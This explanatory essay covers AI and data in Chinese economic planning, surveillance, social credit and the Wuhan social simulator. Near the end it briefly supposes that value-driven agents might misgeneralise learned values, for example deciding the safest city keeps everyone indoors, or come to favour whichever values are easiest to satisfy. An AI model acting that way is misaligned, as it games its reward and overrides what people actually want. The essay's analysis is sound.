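Final users, such as households and builders, want 60 units of steel and 30 of coal. The planner has to order more than this, because production itself uses up both goods. Let A be the table, d the final demand and x the total output. Output has to cover what producers use and what final users want, so x = Ax + d. Rearranged, this is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. With these figures the inverse matrix has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.67, 1.33), to two decimal places. The plan is:

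- steel: 1.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 105
- coal: 0.67 × 60 + 1.33 × 30 = 80

Producers use 45 units of the steel and 50 of the coal, which leaves exactly 60 and 30.

A real economy has millions of products, but a computer can avoid inverting the whole matrix by starting from final demand and repeatedly adding the inputs that each round of production requires. In this example, the totals would go from (60, 30) to (81, 57), then to about (93, 68), and on towards (105, 80). Most products use only a few others directly, so most entries in the table would be zero and the computation would stay manageable. The old objection about thousands of equations is therefore much weaker, at least for simple plans like this one. Plans that choose between production methods over many years are harder to compute.

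Suppose the mines falsely report that they need 0.4 units of steel for each unit of coal, instead of 0.3. The planner does the same calculation, again without error, and orders about 118 units of steel and 86 of coal. The steelworks make 12% more steel than the economy needs. The mines receive about 34 units of steel, use 26 and keep the rest, which they can use if next year's target rises. Final users still get their 60 units of steel and 30 of coal, so no shortage exposes the false report.

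Mines that wanted to look efficient might instead understate how much steel they needed. If they reported 0.2, the plan would be about (94, 75), and final users would be 7.5 units short of steel after the mines took what they actually needed. Computing either plan faster would not correct the false figures behind it.

The equation also needs final demand as an input and can't calculate it. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, a paper on how to compute plans, says of this demand, "We do not concern ourselves with how these plan requirements are arrived at." It also assumes that the planners have effective property rights over all means of production. These simplifications are reasonable in a study of computation, but they leave out the problem Hayek raised. The table also can't include products that nobody has invented yet.

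More computing power solves the problem of computing the plan, but not the other two. AI could help a little with honesty. Software might compare one mine's figures with other mines' figures or sensor readings, and flag suspicious numbers. This would work less well if every mine exaggerated, or if the officials checking the figures also benefited from the exaggeration.

### A market on state platforms

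Wang Binbin and Li Xiaoyan, two economists who work in Sichuan province, accept in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition* (2017) that data alone won't revive planning. Without new institutions, they write, big data would be little different from the computers of the mid-twentieth century. They propose a "plan-oriented market economy" in which the state sets up or controls three internet companies, for data, e-commerce and finance. The companies would own shares in one another and would exist mainly to keep the economy running smoothly rather than to make a profit. Private and state-owned firms would sell through them, much as merchants now sell through Alibaba.

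Firms would make specialised goods to order. For mass-market goods, the platforms would forecast demand from data on people's browsing, purchases, travel, deliveries, income and spending. They would publish monthly, quarterly and annual "production guidance catalogs", with indices of supply and demand updated in real time. Firms would consult these, decide for themselves what to make, and compete for customers.

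The platforms would replace the central planning board, and their forecasts would replace some of the guesswork that firms do now. Consumers would still choose what to buy, and firms of every type of ownership would still compete in markets. The state would still directly plan infrastructure and basic research, and it would regulate how energy and raw material prices are set.

Wang and Li's model for this is a state-owned airport. The aviation authority allots take-off and landing times by mandatory plan. The airport company provides the building, sets service standards and gathers information on flights and passengers, while airlines choose their routes and passengers choose their tickets. The example helpfully shows planning and competition working together, but an airport handles one kind of service with few sellers. Safety also requires central control of the runway, and it is harder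 to find a comparable reason for central control of a consumer market such as shoes.

They favour state ownership because platforms tend towards monopoly, as each new user makes a platform more useful to the others. They think that if there is going to be a monopolist, the state is the more legitimate one. They keep the market because they regard it as "by far the most innovative economic system", and China has to compete with capitalist countries.

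Proponents argue, against Hayek, that big data can "find and use tacit knowledge", meaning the local customs and habits that nobody writes down. A shopping site already infers a customer's tastes from what they look at and buy. Data can also arrive almost immediately, which reduces the delays that made old plans obsolete, and it can show individual preferences that mass production ignored.

This answers part of Hayek's argument well. He assumed that a central authority would have to work with statistics that discard local detail, but a modern platform can keep much of it. However, Wang and Li's examples are mostly about consumers. A purchase record doesn't include a manager's hunch that an idle machine could make something new. They also concede that online life creates new tacit knowledge as well as collecting it.

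The consumer data could also be misleading. The state platforms would promote industries that the government favours by recommending their products first. Some sales would then be due to the recommendations, but the platforms might count them as evidence of demand.

Wang and Li's system would deal better with false reports than a fully planned economy would, though they don't make this argument. Firms would pay for their own inputs, so the mines in the example would have to buy steel they didn't need. The weak point is the platform companies, which would forecast demand, set standards, police sellers and carry out government policy. A company that published a bad forecast would also be supervising the firms that had relied on it. Wang and Li expect flatter organisations, better incentives, government monitoring and customer reviews to prevent the bureaucracy that Lange called "the real danger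 of socialism". They describe the scheme as transitional and in need of "further theoretical proof".

The American website Boing Boing covered the proposal in *Chinese economists say Big Data can replace markets in planned economies* and called it "Surveillance Communism". Private firms are essential to the scheme, so the article's claim that the state would own all substantial assets is a misreading. Its point about surveillance is fair, because the platforms would need detailed records of individual people to plan for their tastes, and Wang and Li say little about privacy.

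### How other Chinese economists replied

The proposals set off an argument among economists in China. *大数据时代政府宏观调控的思维模式* ("The Government's Way of Thinking about Macroeconomic Control in the Era of Big Data"; He Da'an and Yang Yijun, 2018) examined whether a government could use big data and AI to run a planned economy. Two economists at the same university in Hangzhou, Zhu Haijiu and Wang Dongliang (2023), replied in *数字经济的微观基础* ("The Microfoundations of the Digital Economy"). They object that such research leaves out "real people", whose own judgments and actions create the data. They also argue that entrepreneurs need market prices to tell what data are worth.

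He Da'an (2023) has since written that what he calls a "market-type planned economy" (市场型计划经济) would require firms to have complete information and society as a whole to have the highest level of technology. He distinguishes this from the old kind of planning, in which officials made decisions off the top of their heads. He writes that the new kind will be of only theoretical interest for a long time.

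Zhang Weiying of Peking University, a "self-professed Hayekian" according to an article the university reposted, calls a planned economy based on big data a paradox. He argues in his 2024 book *Re-Understanding Entrepreneurship* that big data come from people's spontaneous actions in markets and would disappear if everyone followed government orders (quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek; DBx, 2025). This objection is strong against a plan that replaces the market entirely, but weaker against Wang and Li's proposal, which leaves people free to shop and firms free to compete.

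Xu makes the same point about data but adds an exception. He thinks planning could solve production and distribution if technology stood still and factories only repeated what they had made before. Planning fails when products change, because people often don't know whether they want something until they see it. New products also need investors, who back inventors based on judgements they can't fully put into words or numbers.

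He also argues that a machine can pursue a clear goal, such as winning at chess or making a profit. But the goal of a national economy is the welfare of everyone in it, which nobody can write down as a formula. This shows that people would need to choose an AI planner's aims first, but not that markets serve welfare better, since markets don't have such a formula either.

Some of Xu's claims about technology are out of date. He thought AI would be confined to narrow, fixed goals in familiar settings, but language models now handle many tasks that their designers never individually specified. His argument about honest reporting doesn't depend on what AI can do. He argues that people who fear for their privacy withhold or disguise their views, so the same technology will collect worse data under a worse system. His example is the famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation drive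 of the late 1950s. He writes that one basic cause of the famine was that information couldn't get through, because of a failure of institutions, not technology.

### What the government wants, and who would get the gains

The government's current policy is a market that the state guides with the help of data. Wang and Li present their scheme as consistent with the Party's phrase about the market's "decisive" role. Huang Yiping, an economist, told the Standing Committee of China's legislature that the digital economy was "an important achievement of market-oriented reforms". His text, translated in Bilby's *Five Things on China's Leaders' Minds*, also describes data as the key resource and calls for effective governance of the digital economy. AI Plus fits this policy because it sets targets for using AI but not for what factories should make with it.

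Feng's worries about jobs and wealth have more support in recent Chinese writing than his plan does. An article on Marxism Research Network, a Chinese site for Marxist theory, warns that large platforms buy up smaller rivals, use algorithms to charge customers different prices, and rate delivery riders unfairly. *Коммунисты и ИИ* ("Communists and AI"), a 2026 column in the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*, reports a November 2025 speech by Chen Deli of the AI company DeepSeek. Chen said that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, and that AI companies should warn the public which jobs will go first.

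Wang and Li argued that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines could move into logistics, technology and finance, but AI may now replace workers in those industries too. Kou Zonglai (2018), an economist at Fudan University, had already suggested three options for workers in an essay that he said readers could treat as science fiction. They could do work that AI can't, serve markets too small to be worth serving with AI, or work because they enjoyed it, as Marx imagined. Kou thought that for people to work for enjoyment, society would first have to resolve the conflict between socialised production and private ownership.

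In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, the international relations scholar Di Dongsheng agrees with Feng that AI is bringing the abundance Marx expected, but he doubts that the result will be harmonious. Di is a professor at Renmin University and often exchanges views with officials, including those at the state planning ministry, but the essay is his own. He argues that earlier machines replaced coachmen but created even more jobs for drivers, while AI destroys jobs and creates few new ones because robots will build and repair the robots. He describes a café inside a robotics company where two mechanical arms can make a thousand drinks a day and the human "manager" only restocks the supplies.

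A job would then become a privilege. Most people would contribute mainly by consuming or by giving others emotional support. Society would divide into those who control AI and those it controls. Di would judge whether a country was really socialist by how differently the two groups lived.

One café is thin evidence for such a bold forecast. Di praises China's commercial use of AI as a "bottom-up approach" and never suggests that AI should plan the economy by setting prices or production. He is more concerned with how people would claim a share of the wealth once their labour was no longer needed. Where Marx expected distribution according to need, Di expects "distribution according to disruption" (按闹分配), in which the groups that most alarm the ruling class get the largest subsidies. The phrase is a pun on the socialist slogan "distribution according to work" (按劳分配). He thinks that countries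 with flexible institutions will cope best, but leaves open whether that means free expression and competition, control from above, or a balance of the two.

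## Steering conduct through data and early warning

Qian Xuesen, the engineer who founded China's rocket programme, thought engineers could model and direct society as a whole, including its laws and beliefs as well as its economy. His 1954 book *Engineering Cybernetics* was about machines that correct themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. In 1978 he and two colleagues, Xu Guozhi and Wang Shouyun, published an article presenting systems engineering as a technique for organising and managing. *钱学森系统工程思想的历史启迪和现实意义* (Song Yurong and Lü Chengdong, 2024) describes the book as an important foundation for the article.

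Qian divided the building of socialism into ten kinds of work: democracy, institutions, law, the economy, public health, ideology, culture, infrastructure, ecology and the environment. An "overall design department" (总体设计部) would coordinate them. The name comes from rocketry, where such a department makes sure separately built parts work together. Ma Ainai, a geographer at Peking University, reproduces the scheme in *学习“钱学森的科学思想”* and extends it to 23 areas, including the military and the media. In one version, Ma puts the department inside the state planning ministry.

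Qian thought society was less predictable than a rocket. With Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei, he called it an "open complex giant system", one that exchanges things with its surroundings and has a huge number of different parts whose relations keep changing. Their 1993 English paper, whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Methodology for the Study of Open Complex Giant System*, concludes that engineers can't understand such a system by studying its parts separately. Their alternative was "meta-synthesis", in which experts from many fields would offer judgements and computers would help them combine these with statistics and documents to reach a quantitative result.

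Qian wrote that even then the method allowed only "fairly short-term" forecasts (比较短期的预测计算). After a while people would have to observe society again and adjust the method. He accepted this limit but thought the method was still better than theories detached from reality.

Ma gives a formula from geography, y = a₀x₁^a₁x₂^a₂…xₙ^aₙ, in which each x is a measured ratio and the coefficient and exponents can vary with place and time. The formula can therefore fit almost any past data, but it predicts the future only if someone knows how the exponents will change. Ma accepts that social science can't yet make forecasts entirely by calculation.

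### From feedback to early warning

*Managing the State* (Hoffman, 2017) traces Qian's ideas into "social management" (社会管理), the older name for social governance. Under a method Mao called the mass line, the Party gathers people's scattered ideas, organises them, and teaches them back to the public until people accept them as their own. This resembles an engineer's feedback loop, except that the Party also tries to change what people report. A 1984 report in *People's Daily* claimed that officials needed systems analysis and decision modelling to have "foresight and sagacity".

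Hoffman has also compared the Party to the nervous system that regulates breathing and heartbeat without conscious thought. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, describes Hoffman's argument that this way of thinking directly underlies the technologies used to automate social management. The texts show that officials and scholars talked about society in these terms, but this is weak evidence that Qian's theory led police forces to buy cameras, since police in many countries have bought similar ones without knowing of him. *Digital City* (2005), an article from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, links the theory to technology more closely. It calls a digital city an open complex giant system and recommends meta-synthesis for managing it.

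The 2017 national AI plan made early warning a government aim. According to *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023), an English translation, AI can forecast major trends in infrastructure and "social security", here meaning public safety, not pensions. It can also "timely grasp the change of group awareness and psychology" and respond. AI is the subject of every verb in the plan's sentence, so it is unclear whether an official would decide how to respond. The plan describes the technology as indispensable for social stability.

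In September 2017 Meng Jianzhu, then the Party's head of law enforcement, told officials to use AI against risks to public security. He said AI worked "with a precision and speed unmatchable by humans", as Kania (2017) reports in *Seeking a Panacea*. In his report to the Party Congress the next month, Xi called for the "intelligentization" of social governance. The general aim is therefore official policy, though his report doesn't specify a particular system.

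Chen Yixin, then secretary-general of the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, introduced the phrase "intelligent governance" (智治) in 2019. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, mistakenly calls him the commission's director, a higher post. Chen added intelligent governance to politics, law, morality and self-governance to make "five governances". He told local officials that big data would give them microscopes, X-ray glasses and telescopes for finding risks early. The officials would rely partly on Sharp Eyes, a programme to link video surveillance across the country.

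Suppose a building contractor stops paying its workers. The loop could run like this:

1. **Sense.** Workers call a government hotline, and a neighbourhood official reports a crowd at the site. Many cities use "grid management", which divides the city into small areas and assigns staff to collect information in each.
2. **Predict.** Software combines the reports and rates the risk of a protest as high.
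3. **Intervene.** Officials make the contractor pay, or police detain the worker who is organising the protest.
4. **Measure again.** The system counts calls and crowds over the following week.

Calls may fall whether officials pay the workers or frighten them. If officials judge success by the number of protests, the system will treat the two interventions as equally good. Officials also can't tell whether the prediction was right, since the workers might never have protested. To find out, they would have to leave some randomly chosen high-risk sites alone, and few local leaders would want to explain any protests that followed.

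Some Chinese scholars would automate the whole process, from collecting data to issuing directives. Papagianneas analysed 120 articles on "smart governance" published between 2014 and 2021, chosen from those downloaded more than 250 times. One of them, by a scholar named Wang in 2018, proposes a "smart governance centre" that would collect information from people, businesses and the internet and turn it into "governance directives". Papagianneas observes that humans seem to have disappeared from the decisions. If that reading is right, the proposal is closer to AI guiding society than anything Zhu or Chen Zhimin has proposed. But it is one scholar's design, and the systems Chinese cities have built are much less unified.

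### A city brain and a credit system

Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, began building a "city brain" with the company in 2016, starting with traffic. The software uses video from road cameras, sensor data and vehicle positions to estimate where queues are forming, then changes the timing of traffic lights. It also alerts traffic police to accidents. Officials set the rules for the lights but don't approve every change, so the software acts on its own within narrow limits.

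Alibaba, which sells the system, reported that traffic in the first trial district moved 3% to 5% faster on average, and up to 11% faster on some roads. Later claims about the whole city are harder to assess because Hangzhou also opened metro lines and restricted car use.

The city has since added uses such as parking and health care. The programs do different jobs for different departments, although the name suggests that a single system runs Hangzhou. A program that times traffic lights cannot decide whether a resident should get a hospital bed. But sharing data between the programs would give officials a fuller picture of individual residents.

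Foreigners often describe the social credit system as one national score that rates every citizen and rises or falls with their behaviour. No such score exists. The State Council's 2014 plan for the system covered government, commerce, society and the courts, and different authorities have built different parts of it:

| Part | What it collects | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Court list of defaulters | Names of people and companies that fail to comply with a judgment, often a debt | Courts, airlines and railways, which restrict flights and high-speed trains |
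| Regulators' company records | Licences, inspections and violations | Agencies that inspect companies, award contracts or impose penalties |
| Local pilot schemes | Varies: volunteering, donations, traffic offences | City governments, mostly through small rewards |
| Sesame Credit | Payments and other activity on Alipay | Ant Group, a private company, and businesses that waive deposits |

The belief that social credit is a single score is understandable. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, started residents with 1,000 points and graded them from AAA to D. Sesame Credit scores its users from 350 to 950. Hoffman wrote in 2017 that social credit would cover all of society once fully implemented, and Kania described it as extending state influence to individual behaviour. Both were writing when much of the system was still a plan.

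*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study for the German research institute MERICS, found that the system mainly targeted companies (Drinhausen and Brussee, 2021). Central and local authorities have shared more records since then. In March 2025, the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued 23 measures for the system, none of which creates a personal score for every citizen.

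The real system can still be harsh. By the end of 2018, the court list had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million attempts to buy high-speed train tickets, though the number of people affected is smaller. But the courts were mostly punishing people for ignoring past judgments, which requires a good record of debts and no prediction of future behavior.

### Evidence on unrest

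*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure whether surveillance technology reduces unrest. They counted 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports, and compared the places and dates of the incidents with almost three million government purchasing contracts. In the quarter after unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

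It is harder to show that the purchases then reduced unrest, because places that buy many cameras differ from places that buy few, and local leaders may also hire more police or settle grievances. The team therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but doesn't depend on local politics. Weather that normally favoured protest led to less protest in places that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI than it did elsewhere. The companies also seem to have benefited, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract.

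The weather comparison is clever, but it can't fully separate the effect of cameras from that of everything else a worried local government does. Chinese censors may also keep some protests out of the news, and more surveillance could make that easier. If so, the database would show a larger fall in unrest than occurred. The result is still much better evidence than an official's claim that cameras keep order. It supports deterrence more than prediction, since people may stay home for fear of being recognized even if the software is bad at forecasting who will protest.

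In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu studied what governments do with the information. Chinese counties adopted digital surveillance at different times, so Xu compared changes in counties that had just adopted it with changes over the same years in counties that hadn't. After adoption, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with better services, but that once it can identify them, repressing a few people is cheaper than keeping everyone content.

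This design assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways. That may be wrong if surveillance came first to counties where leaders already expected trouble. If the finding is right, it undermines the promise that better information will make government more responsive. In the unpaid workers example, the county could use the information to identify the organiser and still leave the wages unpaid.

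### Finding 1,000 people among 10 million

Predicting what individuals will do is difficult even for a very accurate system. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning a violent attack. A test flags 99% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
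| Everyone else | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,980 | 9,899,020 | 10,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 100,980 flagged people, or about 0.98%, are true cases, even though someone could truthfully advertise the test as 99% accurate. The share is this low because true cases are rare in the population, with a base rate of one in 10,000. For half of the flagged people to be true cases, the test would have to clear about 99.99% of innocent people.

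The list is still useful, since a person on it is about 98 times as likely to be planning an attack as a resident chosen at random. If police ran a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 1,980 people would remain on the list, and nearly half of them would be true cases. But two programs that use the same phone records will probably make many of the same mistakes. For example, both may flag someone who travels at odd hours because of a night job.

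How much false alarms matter depends largely on what officials do next. Spending an hour on each of the 100,980 flags would occupy about 50 full-time staff for a year, which a large city could afford. A background check harms an innocent person much less than detention does. False alarms also matter less when monitoring crowds at a railway station, because dangerous crowding is more common than terrorism and staff can look at the platform before they close it.

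In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, officials have acted on such flags on a very large scale, using a police data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked documents, the *China Cables*. According to one bulletin in them, the platform identified 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabricated.

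Outsiders can't calculate the platform's accuracy because they don't know how many of those people had planned a crime. But officials interned or detained about two-thirds of the people on the list, which is hard to reconcile with using a flag only as a reason to look more closely. Kania reports that a laboratory for early warning of security risks opened in the regional capital, Urumqi, a month after the week the bulletin covered, with the police among its partners. She expected Xinjiang to be the first place to use methods that would later spread to the rest of the country.

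### Fear, censorship and bad data

Predicting unrest requires data on what people think, and people who fear the state have a reason to hide it. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) tested how much they hide. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Party. The study also used list experiments, in which respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%.

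List experiments are imprecise, and respondents who miscount can distort the result, but a gap of at least 20 percentage points is still large. A model trained on the direct answers would predict that nearly everyone is content. The more a ruler frightens people, the less the ruler can learn from them, a problem scholars often call the dictator's dilemma. The dilemma makes Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge worse.

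Censorship distorts the written record in a similar way. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese edition of Wikipedia. The version trained on Wikipedia associated "democracy" with more favourable words. This difference also affected how the software classified news headlines as positive or negative. A program for monitoring public opinion could have the same bias, and its operators might not notice because the censored text would look normal to them.

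The Party hasn't removed all criticism, though, and what remains can be informative. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) examined 13.2 billion posts on the social network Weibo from 2009 to 2013. They found millions of posts about protests, which helped to predict particular protests. Accusations of corruption helped to predict which officials would later face charges. So an authoritarian government can learn a lot from public complaints if it lets people make them. Censorship on Weibo has tightened since then, which has probably made this source less useful.

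People under surveillance can also learn to avoid it, and those who intend harm have the most reason to learn how the system works. If half of the 1,000 attackers in the example left their phones at home and the test missed them all, it would flag 99% of the other 500, or 495 people, along with the same 99,990 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person was an attacker would fall to about 0.5%.

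The usual reply is that machines can replace dishonest human reports. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law, writes in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that Chinese leaders expect smart devices to report "more sincerely than notoriously unreliable local governments". This is his account of their thinking, not a Party text, but the problem it describes is real. The centre judges local officials by their results, and the officials often supply the figures themselves.

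*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and colleagues, 2022) studied what happened when China automated its air pollution monitoring stations. It made 654 separate comparisons of readings from just before and just after the change. Reported levels of PM10, a type of fine dust, rose by 35% and stayed higher, although there was no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day of the switch. The old readings had been much too low, partly because of poor measurement and probably also because officials had falsified them. After the figures became more accurate, people searched online more for face masks and air filters.

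So sensors can correct false reports by a large amount, but officials can still interfere with the sensors. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into monitoring equipment to make the air seem cleaner, and a court later convicted them. National inspectors could detect this because they can measure dust again with another device. They have no comparable way to check a camera's estimate of whether a crowd is angry, or a program's prediction that a worker will protest.

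The data also do not automatically reach the people who need them. Hoffman saw poorly connected security agencies as one of the main obstacles to automating social management. Several of the Chinese scholars Papagianneas reviews agree. In 2019, Shen and Zhu complained that departments used only the data they generated themselves, and warned against "techno-optimism". Zhang and Zhou argue that departments have too little incentive to share. Others propose common standards and a national platform. But local leaders who used to falsify reports can instead choose which recordings to send, and Papagianneas notes that lower governments might refuse to give their data to higher ones.

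## The simulated city of Wuhan and AI driven by built-in values

Sensors and police records cover what people have already done. Officials who want to know how residents would react to a new rule have to guess or test it on some of them. The PKU-Wuhan institute built its large social simulator (大型社会模拟器) so that officials could test rules on simulated people first.

### From Beijing to Optics Valley

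The simulator grew out of Zhu Songchun's search for an alternative to large language models. Zhu specialised in computer vision as a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, then moved back to China in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). A profile on BIGAI's website presents him as challenging the language-model approach. In an earlier study of BIGAI, CSET described its method as "small data, big task", meaning that a system should learn to do a lot from few examples, roughly as a child does. Zhu told high-level state bodies that his AGI project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite under Mao.

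According to Hannas and colleagues, the PKU-Wuhan institute opened in November 2022 in the East Lake High-tech Development Zone, also called Optics Valley, to build the simulator. Its executive director, Wu Zhiqiang, had also worked in the United States, as a professor of electrical engineering in Ohio. In June 2024 Wu announced that the basic platform was complete, and the institute released version 1.0 at a forum that October.

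In speeches, announcements and papers, the developers have outlined how the simulator should work. Suppose the district is considering banning cars from a shopping street on weekday mornings.

1. The institute combines de-identified data on individuals, groups and public services. For this question it would need to know at least where people live and work and how they travel.
2. It creates agents that stand for residents, for organisations such as shops and schools, and for government bodies. Each has its own abilities and motives. A commuter agent wants to get to work, and a shop agent wants customers.
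3. It puts the agents into a three-dimensional copy of Optics Valley, an area of about 518 square kilometres, with simulated households, businesses and public institutions.
4. Researchers introduce the ban and let the agents react. Some commuters take another road, and some shops lose trade. The researchers can then run the same morning again with a shorter ban or none.
5. Officials get the comparison as advice, and decide.

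Chen Shuo, who runs BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said in March 2025 that the simulator could work out "the long-term impact of different social decisions". He also spoke of a virtual society of millions of people. Optics Valley has only 1.18 million, so either the developers have a larger area in mind or the wording (or its translation) is imprecise.

### What the institute has shown

The uses reported so far are more modest. In *AI social simulator released* (2024), the Party-owned *Global Times* wrote that seven schools in the zone had used the platform for bullying alerts, fitness assessments and virtual-reality classrooms. Three neighbourhoods had run pilots that simulated emergency evacuations in virtual reality and helped deal with residents who throw things from tall buildings.

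These are odd uses for a policy simulator. Software that sends alerts about bullying has to monitor real pupils, and a virtual-reality classroom is a way of teaching, so neither requires a forecast of how a population would respond to a policy. The evacuations come closer because they involve simulating a crowd, but the newspaper doesn't mention any comparison with a real drill. The institute has evidently built something that schools and neighbourhoods can use, but its claim to forecast the effects of policy remains unproven.

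The fullest public account is the feature published in *Science* in September 2025, which the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence republished on a Peking University website. It is unclear whether the journal's editors commissioned it or the institute paid for it. The reprint has no byline or advertising label. *Science* sells sponsored features, and this one resembles them because it quotes only Zhu and one of his collaborators and contains no test results. Either way, the feature was not peer-reviewed and is weak evidence that the simulator works.

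### Two meanings of one phrase

The collaborator is Lyu Peng, a social-simulation researcher at Central South University in Changsha who is also affiliated with the Wuhan institute. In *Key Ideas and Practical Approaches of Intelligent Social Governance*, Lyu points out that the Chinese phrase for "intelligent social governance" (智能社会治理) has two meanings. If "intelligent" describes the governance, the phrase means using AI to govern society. Lyu calls this the current model and counts city brains as part of it. If "intelligent" describes the society, the phrase means governing a society that is itself full of AI, which is his future model.

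He wants China to move steadily from the first to the second. In 2021 the central government named Wuhan among the first group of experimental bases for this. Lyu presents the simulator as a "replica" of the future society. Officials could use it to run experiments that are cheap, repeatable and reversible. Experiments in real cities have none of these advantages. They can't be repeated under the same conditions, and a family that has moved house because of a failed policy can't easily move back.

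Any country where AI agents trade, drive and give advice will need some version of Lyu's second kind of governance. His vision of a "low-entropy" society, a term from physics for a state with little disorder, is more contentious. Protests, street markets and new businesses all add some disorder, so a government pursuing this aim would have to decide which kinds to tolerate. Lyu also wants to popularise these ideas to strengthen the public's "cognitive alignment", which seems to mean that people would adapt rather than AI systems.

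### An agent that sets its own tasks

The simulated residents' motives come from Zhu's theory of value-driven AGI, in which values move a system to act and learn. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu co-wrote, describes any agent by three components. U is its set of skills, such as recognising objects. V is its set of value functions, each measuring how well things are going in one respect, such as health, wealth or peace. C is the cognitive architecture, which chooses among the skills and values and makes plans.

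Their main example is a hungry agent in a kitchen. A value selector, V_select(V; θ_agent), uses the agent's profile, θ_agent, to pick the values that matter at the moment, in this case food. A very diligent agent might pick responsibility instead and go on working. The agent selects useful skills, such as vision and movement, and builds a "parse graph", a network of the objects around it and their relations ("the pot is on the stove"). It then imagines a future graph in which its chosen value is higher because it has a meal. Its task is to get from the present graph to the future one.

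To carry out the task, the agent looks for the way of acting that gives the highest expected total of γᵗ × r(stateₜ, actionₜ) over all time steps t. Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, normally below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. Afterwards the agent uses the results to adjust its selectors, so experience changes both what it pursues and how.

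The values have three levels. An agent starts with its own interests, such as safety and comfort (V₀). Once it has satisfied these, its values extend to relations with others, including reputation and responsibility (V₊), and eventually to the good of a group or society (V₊₊). It can acquire new values on its own or from demonstrations by experienced agents, as children learn from their parents. Designers therefore build in only the first values and a way of acquiring more.

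Developers train chatbots to do what users ask, whereas Zhu's agent would work out its own tasks. This contrast has weakened now that companies train language models to carry out long tasks as agents, though the *Science* feature claims that these models mainly mimic people and don't pursue goals autonomously. Zhu has called the relationship between such models and his agent "symbiosis". In a March 2025 speech that Hannas and colleagues quote, he compared large models to the human subconscious and said that his group wanted to build the decision-making part on top.

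An explicit list of values has an advantage, because an engineer could see that an agent had chosen comfort over responsibility. But a function labelled "safety" may not match what people mean by safety. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. The values a machine has learned could agree with a person's real values on every outcome in some set, yet rate outcomes outside that set very differently. An agent might judge safety correctly in every kitchen and street it has seen, and still conclude that the safest city is one where nobody may go outdoors. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, presumably because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has tested.

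He and colleagues don't remove this problem. They treat the value of a scene as an unknown function that the agent learns from feedback, which they admit is fuzzy and variable. The selector also gives more weight to values that have brought high rewards, so an agent might come to prefer whichever values are easiest to satisfy.

Their proofs instead concern whether an agent's skills and values ever stop changing. In the simplest case, they write the whole state (C, U, V) as z and let it change according to dz/dt = Az, so that z at time t is e^(At) times its starting point. If every eigenvalue of the matrix A (the growth rates along its natural directions) is negative, the system settles at zero. Taken literally, that would leave the agent with no skills or values, so the equation only illustrates convergence. More realistic equations could show that an agent's values become stable, but stable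 values can still be bad.

The evidence that such agents work is also thin. The *Science* feature describes Tong Tong, BIGAI's simulated child, who "grew" from three years old to six between 2024 and 2025 and learned to negotiate for what she wanted, but it doesn't explain how anyone measured her age. *TongSIM* (2025) introduces a simulated world with 115 indoor scenes and large urban areas for testing several kinds of agents. Agents trained by reward or run by language models did well at particular tasks there, but had serious trouble with long-term planning, complex spatial reasoning and social norms. A realistic virtual resident would need at least to plan ahead and follow social norms.

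### Does the Party supply the values?

According to Hannas and colleagues, the Wuhan AI is "imbued with the Chinese Communist Party's pre-defined values". They think developers built in these values partly to protect the Party's priorities, so that whatever the AI learns and produces will suit the Party's needs.

They base this on their own earlier report and on a 2024 paper about the Tong test, the benchmark for Zhu's agents. That paper lists "social value" and "group value" among its standards. Caring about one's group is part of most moral traditions, so these terms alone are poor evidence of Party doctrine.

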